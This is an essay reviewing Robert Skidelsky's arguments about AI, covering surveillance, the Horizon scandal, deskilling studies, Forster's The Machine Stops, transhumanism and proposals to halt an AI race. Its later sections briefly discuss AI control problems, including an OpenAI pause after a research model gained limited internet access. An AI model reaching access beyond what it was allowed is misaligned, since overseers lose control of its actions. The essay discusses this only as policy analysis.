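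His suspicion of the state also led him to see a plan where there may have been none. According to The Spectator Australia's *The balance of power between humans and machines* (2023), he thought banks and states were phasing out cash to monitor spending more closely. The reviewer found it more likely that the pandemic had sped up a long trend, because people did not want to handle contaminated notes and coins. Fear of contamination explains the acceleration better than the trend itself, which probably owes more to the ease of paying by card. Skidelsky's concern about surveillance does not depend on a deliberate plan, however. His preface warns that surveillance may creep up on people "unobserved, and even unintended", and card payments leave a record whatever people's reasons for using them.

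### What went wrong with Horizon

Skidelsky's main British example of digital control was Horizon, the accounting software that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Horizon showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office prosecuted the sub-postmasters who ran the branches. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of them of offences such as theft and false accounting. In his 2024 interview in The Jordan Times, Skidelsky used the case to show that digital surveillance carries risks beyond the loss of freedom and privacy. Later that year he told the Institute for New Economic Thinking that nobody can hold a system to account if nobody understands it.

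In the second interview he also said that courts had convicted thousands, an overestimate, and that no one really knew the machine was faulty. The latter claim understates the Post Office's responsibility. In a House of Lords debate transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*, a speaker said that the Post Office had disclosed no error logs for the 18 years before 2019, although any large computer system keeps them. The defendants therefore could not see records that existed.

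The law made this worse. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, and a defendant without the logs can hardly produce that evidence. Peers blamed the presumption for contributing to the convictions in a proposed amendment, reproduced in the campaigning blog Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*. The presumption was still in force in March 2026, when a peer called it an "absurdity" in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

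Horizon is therefore mainly a case of people trusting a faulty machine. Accurate surveillance of the branch accounts would have cleared the sub-postmasters, who needed disclosure and a fair burden of proof rather than stronger privacy laws. The case resembles the Panopticon in one way, because the Post Office could see into the branches' accounts but the branches could not see into its system. Horizon was not AI, but the scandal may be a warning about it. *Government warned over AI use* reports the Labour peer Lord Browne's argument that AI systems are far more complex, which would make their errors harder for a defendant to find.

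### Why smarter machines might need duller users

The judges and investigators who believed Horizon acted much as Skidelsky expected users of clever machines to act. His interviewer in The Jordan Times asked whether reliance on machines might produce "moral idiots", people less able to make moral choices. He answered that only moral idiots would accept an algorithm's judgments as infallible. Skidelsky had more sympathy with the view that the smarter the machine, the duller its users must be, so that they do not interfere with it, than with the usual argument for upskilling, that smarter machines need smarter people to control them. Once a system is right more often than its operators, managers may start to see human judgment as a source of error and have a reason to remove it from the process.

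Taylorism had already moved the thinking in manual work from the workshop to the planning office. Taylor broke each job into small motions, timed them, and told workers exactly how to perform them. In *The Programmed Prospect Before Us* (2014), Skidelsky reviewed a book by Simon Head about the same methods in offices, shops and warehouses. Head distinguished "process", a prescribed series of operations, from "practice", the knowledge and skill that workers build up by doing a job. He argued that business software displaces practice. Skidelsky added that the software combines Taylor's method with Bentham's surveillance, because the same network can set a warehouse worker's next task and track whether the worker does it on time.

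Skidelsky thought Head was too ready to believe the engineers' manuals, and noted that workers resist. Flight attendants at Cathay Pacific, for example, responded to a speed-up in 2012 by threatening to stop smiling. He also thought wider education had offset much of the deskilling caused by the division of labour. His deeper objection was that Head wanted to save jobs that might soon disappear. If software can reduce a worker to something like a robot, the employer may as well buy the robot, so deskilling would be only a stage on the way to replacing the worker.

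Head's book was called *Mindless: Why Smarter Machines Are Making Dumber Humans*, and ten years later Skidelsky's American edition had the same main title. Skidelsky also used the word in a philosophical sense. He held that a brain processes information, while a mind is aware of what it is doing and cannot be reduced to a brain, so a machine could copy everything the brain does and remain mindless. In *A Tale of Frankenstein* (2024), a lecture at Bard College, he quoted a warning that people who learn to think like algorithms become less intelligent.

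Skidelsky gave the example of a worker who makes acceptable shoes by following instructions in augmented-reality goggles. It would be odd to say that this worker knows how to make shoes. Skidelsky thought that invisible mending, handwriting and doctors' knowledge of their patients were disappearing in a similar way. He also said, mistakenly, that London taxi drivers no longer had to do "the knowledge", the test of the city's streets. Drivers of licensed black cabs still have to pass it. The skill has survived where a regulator requires it, even though satellite navigation is available to every driver.

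An old counterargument is that tools free the mind for harder things. Skidelsky attributed it to the historian Arnold Toynbee, among others, in *Presentation for the Miami Book Fair* (2024). Sailors who took up the sextant lost some of their skill in reading the stars, and satellite navigation later made the sextant unnecessary, but ships reach port more reliably than before. Skidelsky granted that new technology forces workers to learn new skills, sometimes more theoretical ones. He even thought that machines had enhanced people's humanity in the past, and that the danger came from machines doing a growing share of the work.

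Losing a skill matters a great deal when people still need it to do the task without the machine or to notice when the machine is wrong, but does little harm otherwise.

### Three studies of people who used AI

Doctors are in that position. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and after four Polish centres introduced AI for detecting polyps at the end of 2021. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards.

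A fall of six percentage points in three months is alarming, but AI may not have caused all of it. The researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random to work with or without AI. The centres also became much busier, with examinations rising from 795 to 1,382. Even when doctors used AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, below the earlier unaided rate. The doctors may have lost more skill in three months than AI could make up for, but a change in workload or patients seems at least as likely an explanation.

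An experiment with programmers offers firmer evidence about cause and effect, although it concerns learning a skill rather than losing one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software developers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and gave a randomly chosen half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the other group averaged 67 per cent. The assisted group finished the tasks about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score much better than those who let it write the code, but they had chosen to work that way and may already have been keener learners. The study was small and tested people just after one session.

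In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught each of 194 Harvard physics students one topic in a lively, well-designed class and another at home with an AI tutor. Students improved more than twice as much with the tutor, and typically spent 49 minutes on it instead of an hour in class. But their teachers had built the tutor for this purpose, given it worked solutions, and told it to lead students through one step at a time. The experiment covered two topics and tested students straight away, so it does not show how much they remembered months later.

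These results count against Skidelsky's rule that smarter machines need duller users. The Harvard tutor was a capable machine that worked by making students do the thinking. The two workplace studies are less comforting, because employers usually buy software to get a job done and have little reason to pay for a version that teaches. Head had blamed business culture rather than technology, and had pointed to German firms where workers share in management. Skidelsky replied in 2014 that such firms had become rare, which supports his fear better than his rule does. None of the three studies measured moral judgment, so "moral idiots" remains a conjecture, with Horizon as its best illustration.

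### "The Machine Stops"

A breakdown becomes much more dangerous if people can no longer do things for themselves. In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined an extreme case in which almost everyone lives underground, alone in a small hexagonal room, and a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation by video. The Open University's *How an obscure 1909 novella that foretold the internet can guide us* notes that few of them seem unhappy. They have forgotten that people built the Machine, and they come to worship it.

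Vashti, a lecturer, is content with this life. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world, persuades her to visit him in person. He tells her that he climbed to the surface without permission and saw the hills, and that the authorities have threatened him with "Homelessness", which means expulsion to the surface and almost certain death. Years later he warns her that the Machine is stopping. The music develops faults, then the bathwater smells and the beds fail to appear. People complain about each defect at first, then get used to it. The apparatus that should repair the Machine needs repair itself, and nobody alive understands the whole system. When the Machine stops, Vashti and Kuno find each other and die together in the ruins. Kuno is consoled by knowing that other people, whom he has seen, are living on the surface.

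Skidelsky turned to Forster's story after 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers. In *Letter to the TLS on AI 22nd of July*, sent to the Times Literary Supplement, he listed cancelled flights, postponed operations and failed payments, and said he was surprised that nobody had mentioned Forster. In his interview with the Institute for New Economic Thinking, he used the story to argue that novelists have foresight, and named dependence on networks as one of four threats to human survival. He said many people would starve if the networks stopped.

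Skidelsky retold the ending of Forster's story in two incompatible ways. In the letter, survivors wonder whether some fool will start the Machine again, and one replies that humanity has learnt its lesson. In the interview, everyone dies. Forster gives the exchange about restarting the Machine to Vashti and Kuno, who are about to die, while the people on the surface live on. The difference matters to Skidelsky's argument because the survivors had learnt to live without the Machine.

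The comparison with the outage holds where many organisations depend on the same component. Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of Windows computers. It still grounded aircraft around the world because many airlines, like many hospitals and banks, used the same security software and received the update almost at once. Using the same software was efficient for each organisation, but it gave them all a single point of failure.

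The comparison fails because engineers could repair the damage from the CrowdStrike outage, whereas Forster's civilisation dies because it has no such engineers left. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, and engineers then restored many of the machines by hand, one at a time, by starting them in safe mode and deleting a file. As Skidelsky writes in his letter, the disruption lasted for hours and in some cases days. A mass famine would need a far wider failure that nobody could repair, and the outage is not evidence that such a failure is likely.

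The slow decline in Forster's story is closer to Skidelsky's worry about lost skills than to a day of airport disruption. In his prologue, Skidelsky wrote that people use computers with hardly more understanding than their ancestors had of natural forces, and that this gives power to those who control the machines, as ignorance of nature once gave power to priests. Most users have never understood their machines, but that alone is not fatal if enough specialists do. The risk would grow if specialists also came to rely on AI for work they could no longer check. The weaker quiz scores of the programmers who used AI suggest this might happen.

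Societies can reduce this kind of dependence without giving up machines. Hospitals can rehearse working on paper, doctors can do some examinations unaided, and shops can keep accepting cash. Cash still worked when payment systems crashed in July 2024, which is a stronger reason to keep it than fears of a plot by the banks.

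## Superintelligence, the arms race and whether AI can be controlled

In Forster's story, people die because the Machine stops. Skidelsky also feared that machines would keep working and that people would lose control of them or use them to destroy one another. His view of this danger changed over time.

### Could AI cause human extinction?

In *The Machine Age*, Skidelsky appears to rule out superintelligence in one passage but treats it as a possible danger in another. The Spectator Australia's reviewer quoted the sentence "Science tells us that we cannot create such a being" and replied that nobody could yet have a science of something that did not exist. The review leaves out the lines leading up to that sentence. In the glossary, Skidelsky described superintelligence as "as yet only in contemplation" and warned that, if it came, it might enslave or destroy people.

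His later warnings rely on other dangers. The extinction he warned of in *The Jordan Times* in 2024 could come through worsened nuclear and climate dangers, without a superintelligence. Later that year he told the Institute for New Economic Thinking that the line between conventional and nuclear war had blurred, and that AI encourages people to think better technology can fix whatever technology has broken. At Bard College that November he said people should worry about the AI they already had or knew how to make rather than conscious machines. By July 2025, in *Humans and Machines*, Skidelsky took AGI seriously as a threat to jobs but found military AI more frightening, because it might leave no civilians to enjoy the benefits.

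Most of this is consistent, since people could destroy themselves with AI far short of superintelligence. The exception is the sentence from 2023, because two years later Skidelsky was discussing AGI as a real prospect and noting that some people call it superintelligence.

Some of the confusion comes from Skidelsky's interest in consciousness. In a June 2024 lecture at the Brompton Oratory, a London church, he described the "singularity" as the moment when a machine becomes aware of itself. Even if he was right that a mind is more than a brain, that offers little protection from machines that lack minds. A chess program beats people without being aware that it is playing, and a program might plan a war without being aware of that either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which Skidelsky quoted, concerns what a machine can do and leaves open whether it is conscious.

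The supposed verdict of science looks much weaker now than it did in 2023. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. AI was still not superintelligent in the glossary's sense of beating people at every task, since in November Claude Fable 5.2 fell short on more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. But that result shows only what AI could not yet do, and Skidelsky needed a reason why no machine could ever do it.

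### Victor Frankenstein and John von Neumann

Skidelsky's *Frankenstein in Fact and Fiction* (2024), the published text of his Bard lecture, is about people who set out to create gods but made monsters. In Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, Victor Frankenstein first wants to banish disease, but then a hunger for power takes over. Skidelsky quotes Victor's dying advice to avoid ambition, even in science, and adds that science can never be innocent.

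Skidelsky stopped quoting too soon, because Victor immediately takes the advice back, saying that another may succeed where he failed. Skidelsky also left out the episode most relevant to his own question, in which Victor agrees to make the creature a mate, then destroys her unfinished body because he fears that their descendants would threaten humanity for generations. Victor shows restraint here, but only after making a creature he cannot control, and it takes revenge by killing his friend and his bride.

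The lecture presents the Hungarian-born mathematician John von Neumann (1903–57) as a real-life Frankenstein. He worked on the atomic bomb and the early computer and helped found game theory. In Skidelsky's telling, von Neumann hoped to derive all of mathematics from a finite set of axioms and to give society an equally secure basis. In 1930 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Disappointed, von Neumann turned to weapons, accepted evil as a means to good, and recommended a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union before it had its own bombs.

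Much of this portrait comes from *The MANIAC* (2023), a novel by Benjamín Labatut that Skidelsky called a book about von Neumann. Because it is fiction, its dialogue is poor evidence of what von Neumann said. One line that Skidelsky quotes, "For progress there is no cure", is authentic. It comes from von Neumann's essay *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), in which he argued that bans would not work because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. He put his hope in human patience, flexibility and intelligence.

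Skidelsky ended his lecture close to the same view. He asked whether society could stop some lines of research by refusing to fund them, or allow only those with indisputable benefits, such as medicine. But he admitted that no benefit is unmixed and that any balance between good and bad will be somewhat arbitrary. He also granted that von Neumann could have defended himself by saying that his weapons and computers had held off nuclear war for about seventy years. The two men agreed that the line between good and bad is blurred, but Skidelsky still wanted to draw it.

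### The case against transhumanism

Skidelsky's present-day Frankensteins were billionaires, scientists and philosophers who hope that superintelligence will save humanity from itself. He called their creed transhumanism, and named Bostrom, Toby Ord and William MacAskill as its leading thinkers. He reconstructed their reasoning as a chain:

1. An action is right if it produces the most utility in the long run, and no means are forbidden in advance.
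2. Everyone's utility counts equally, including that of people not yet born, so the living make up a tiny fraction of the total.
3. Intelligence is what creates value, so maximising utility means maximising intelligence.
4. Machines will overtake human intelligence, design still better machines and spread through the cosmos, which makes them humanity's heirs.
5. These heirs must have moral rules before they take over, but people do not agree on any, so nobody can guarantee that the new god will be kind.

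The description of Ord as counting heads is accurate, since he holds that almost everything of value lies in the future. If 8 billion people are alive and 800 billion are still to come, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 8 billion future lives on average, as many as are alive now. Skidelsky feared that people who reason this way would be tempted to override common decency for an abstract good.

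Ord and MacAskill deny that good outcomes justify any action. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill writes that it is wrong to do harm even when doing so would have the best consequences. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) warns readers not to treat high stakes as a reason to give up their integrity, and argues that people have a duty to protect the future partly because of what they owe past generations. But these limits don't come from adding up consequences, and that arithmetic always creates pressure to break them. In November 2023 a New York jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to longtermist causes, of defrauding customers of his cryptocurrency exchange. One case cannot show that the philosophy led to the fraud, but Skidelsky had reason to worry about temptation.

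He also objected that nobody can predict the distant effects of an action. That is a serious problem for most plans to improve the far future, but less so for preventing extinction, which requires knowing only that an extinct species has no future.

Skidelsky's reconstruction goes wrong in equating value with intelligence. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, so a highly intelligent machine might care only about making paperclips. Bostrom also imagines a highly advanced civilisation in which nobody is conscious, which he compares to a Disneyland without children. Neither outcome would be a tragedy if intelligence were the source of value.

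Part of Skidelsky's objection still holds. Ord's definition of "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agent that people may create, so the future he wants to protect need not contain human beings as we know them. Skidelsky believed that imperfection makes people human and that culture grows out of it, so for him a race of flawless successors would be a loss, however happy they were. The two men disagree about what is worth preserving, and no calculation of utility will settle that disagreement.

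In his account of machines improving themselves, Skidelsky quoted a remark that people who had built one ultra-intelligent machine would never need to invent anything else. He left out an important condition. The mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote the remark in 1965, added that it holds only if the machine is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. The idea of machines improving themselves has become less fanciful. In November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

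Skidelsky thought the transhumanists were too entranced to consider stopping. The New Statesman (2023) made a similar complaint about technologists who warn of disaster and carry on. As evidence, Skidelsky quoted Ord's statement that a permanent freeze on technology would probably be an existential catastrophe. But Ord meant all technology, not just AI, and he put the chance that misaligned AI will destroy humanity's potential within a century at one in ten, far above his figure for nuclear war. The logic that Skidelsky called mad, followed consistently, favours patience. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over ten million years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

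Bostrom partly answers Skidelsky's objection about moral rules. Programmers need not settle ethics first, because they could tell the machine to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The objection still holds to the extent that someone would have to decide whose wishes count and what "more clearly" means, and in a race that person would probably work for whoever is ahead. Skidelsky said much less about the more basic problem that developers do not yet know how to make a very capable system reliably follow any rule, even one that everybody accepts.

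Skidelsky also merged longtermism with transhumanism, though a longtermist may want future people to be just like us, and a transhumanist may care only about enhancing people now alive. Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, fits Skidelsky's label best. Skidelsky cited the philosopher Émile Torres as calling transhumanism perhaps the most dangerous secular belief system in the world, but Torres had said this of longtermism, in the essay *Against Longtermism* (2021).

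Skidelsky's description of Bostrom's and MacAskill's institutes was out of date. He said in November 2024 that Bostrom headed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which had closed that April. Hilary Greaves, not MacAskill, was the founding director of the Global Priorities Institute. Skidelsky was right that technology fortunes paid for much of this work, but he named Elon Musk and Peter Thiel and left out the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, whose money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

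### Can rivals stop a race?

Skidelsky made his main parliamentary speech on AI on 24 July 2023. Lord Ravensdale opened the debate in the House of Lords (2023) by arguing that even an unlikely catastrophe justifies heavy spending if it is bad enough. Baroness Stowell warned that scaremongering about the future could distract from present risks. *Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the text of Skidelsky's speech, discusses an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, which called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems. The letter also proposed outside audits, control of access to computing power, new regulators, legal liability for harm and more safety research. Skidelsky called these ideas "very sensible and very difficult".

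Skidelsky saw two obstacles to controlling AI. States would struggle to agree on what good AI is, and none of them had a reason to stop funding work that promised a military advantage. He said nobody pauses in the middle of an arms race, so "the race itself has to stop", which would take international cooperation that did not exist. He was also suspicious of the industry's "repentant Frankensteins". His website lists one other Lords speech under AI, from September 2024, but it was about who should oversee regulators.

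The military problem came to dominate Skidelsky's thinking. In a May talk, *Robots as Weapons of War*, Skidelsky (2025) asked what happens to AI when governments see international relations as inherently warlike. He answered in the July essay that all restraints on civilian AI disappear, because each side must make sure its AI is better than the enemy's. He thought earlier treaties on gas, nuclear and biological weapons had some success because inspectors could identify the weapons. AI, by contrast, is spread across drones, intelligence, hacking and command systems. UnHerd illustrates the blurred boundary between civilian and military technology with the small drones that hobbyists and farmers fly, which have already become weapons.

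The history is more mixed than he allowed. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas without providing for inspections, and fear of retaliation did much to keep gas off Europe's battlefields in the Second World War. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors either, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles provided for inspections, and the two superpowers destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. Enemy states can therefore agree on limits, but a ban that nobody can check is fragile unless cheating brings a swift penalty.

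Several peers relied on such precedents in January 2026, when the House of Lords (2026) debated an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Skidelsky did not speak. Lord Hunt, who opened the debate, cited the missile treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Lord Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and said every country had signed within two years, although universal ratification took until 2009. Industry also had substitutes for those chemicals, whereas a country that gives up superintelligence has no substitute for it.

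Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium was desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Lord Markham feared that a one-sided halt would let North Korea or al-Qaeda win, since whoever got there first would probably take everything. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said at Davos that month that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined.

Markham's and Hassabis's views imply different requirements for an agreement. If each side would most like to carry on while its rival stops, both will cheat unless someone can punish them. If they would rather all stop, and race only because they fear being left behind, reliable inspection may be enough. Skidelsky assumed that governments were in the first, harsher situation.

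Inspection is also more practical than Markham suggested when he said superintelligence would be much easier to hide than a nuclear programme. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the computing equipment at Colossus 2, the largest site, at 946 megawatts, about the output of a nuclear reactor. Inspectors could find a site like that, but they could not easily find copies of a finished model or tell what an army does with one. Skidelsky's point about identifiable weapons is therefore a stronger objection to a ban on military AI than to a halt to training ever larger models, although the halt would become harder to enforce if training got much cheaper.

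An AI company can pause despite rivalry, at least briefly. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It then resumed frontier training without live internet access, and with a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But the pause lasted only eleven days, dealt with a specific fault and lost OpenAI little ground, so it is almost no evidence of whether a government would give up a military advantage for years.

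Skidelsky noted that the Cold War's rules and hotline came only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In his summary of the book, he borrowed the economist Albert Hirschman's idea of an "optimal crisis", one severe enough to change minds without wiping out humanity. He added that nobody can arrange such a crisis or should try. The OpenAI incident may have been a very small crisis of this kind, and it changed the rules at one company.

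### What a halt would cost

In the January debate, Lord Patel opposed a moratorium partly because medicine needs AI to discover how proteins cause and prevent disease. Lord Tarassenko pointed out that AlphaFold is already superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins. A ban on general superintelligence could exempt such specialized tools, but it might still delay treatments that only a more general system would find. The mathematical results of October 2026 suggest that such a ban could mean losing a lot of knowledge.

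Skidelsky dealt briefly with AI's medical benefits in his 2025 essay. He considered an AI that predicts the onset of 1,000 diseases, and answered that the quality of life matters more than its length. That is a fair reply to people who want to live to 150, but a weak one to a forty-year-old whose cancer a doctor could have caught sooner.

Skidelsky's ethics makes it harder for him to defend a delay. He accused the longtermists of caring about abstract humanity instead of the neighbour in front of them, but a neighbour who is ill today has the most to lose from waiting. Bostrom's arithmetic can justify a delay because it gives so much weight to future people. Skidelsky could answer that a catastrophe would kill the neighbour too, but he would then have to say how likely a catastrophe is, and he never gave a probability.

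Calling himself a "neo-Luddite", Skidelsky argued that innovation had reached the point of diminishing returns and that the threat of destruction now outweighed its small remaining benefits. He asked readers how many improvements of the past fifty years they could do without. People with HIV could not do without their drugs, which date from that period. His conclusion depends on the size of the danger and doesn't really need the claim about diminishing returns. Even large benefits would not be worth a serious risk of extinction, though small ones might be worth a negligible risk.

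### Religion as a source of limits

Skidelsky thought people could not decide which machines to refuse until they knew what they were trying to protect, which he saw as ultimately a religious question. He told the Lords in 2023 that all faiths must take part in any global conversation about AI. At the Brompton Oratory he said that humans should stop playing at God and ask what God wants of them, and he urged believers to find a common language with secular people who fear the same dangers. Seven weeks after his death, the Archbishop of Canterbury opened the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) debate on human relationships and society. She tied human dignity to weakness and limitation, much as he had.

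However, the difficulty he raised against the transhumanists also applies to religion, since believers disagree about morals too. The Bishop of Hereford, who supported a moratorium in January, told peers that love led some of them to favour assisted dying and others to oppose it.

Lord Hunt's best example suggests that agreement on ultimate values may not be necessary. In the 1980s, when scientists could keep human embryos alive for only two days, Mary Warnock's committee proposed that they should not experiment on embryos more than 14 days old. Parliament later made the limit law, though its members still disagreed about what an embryo is.
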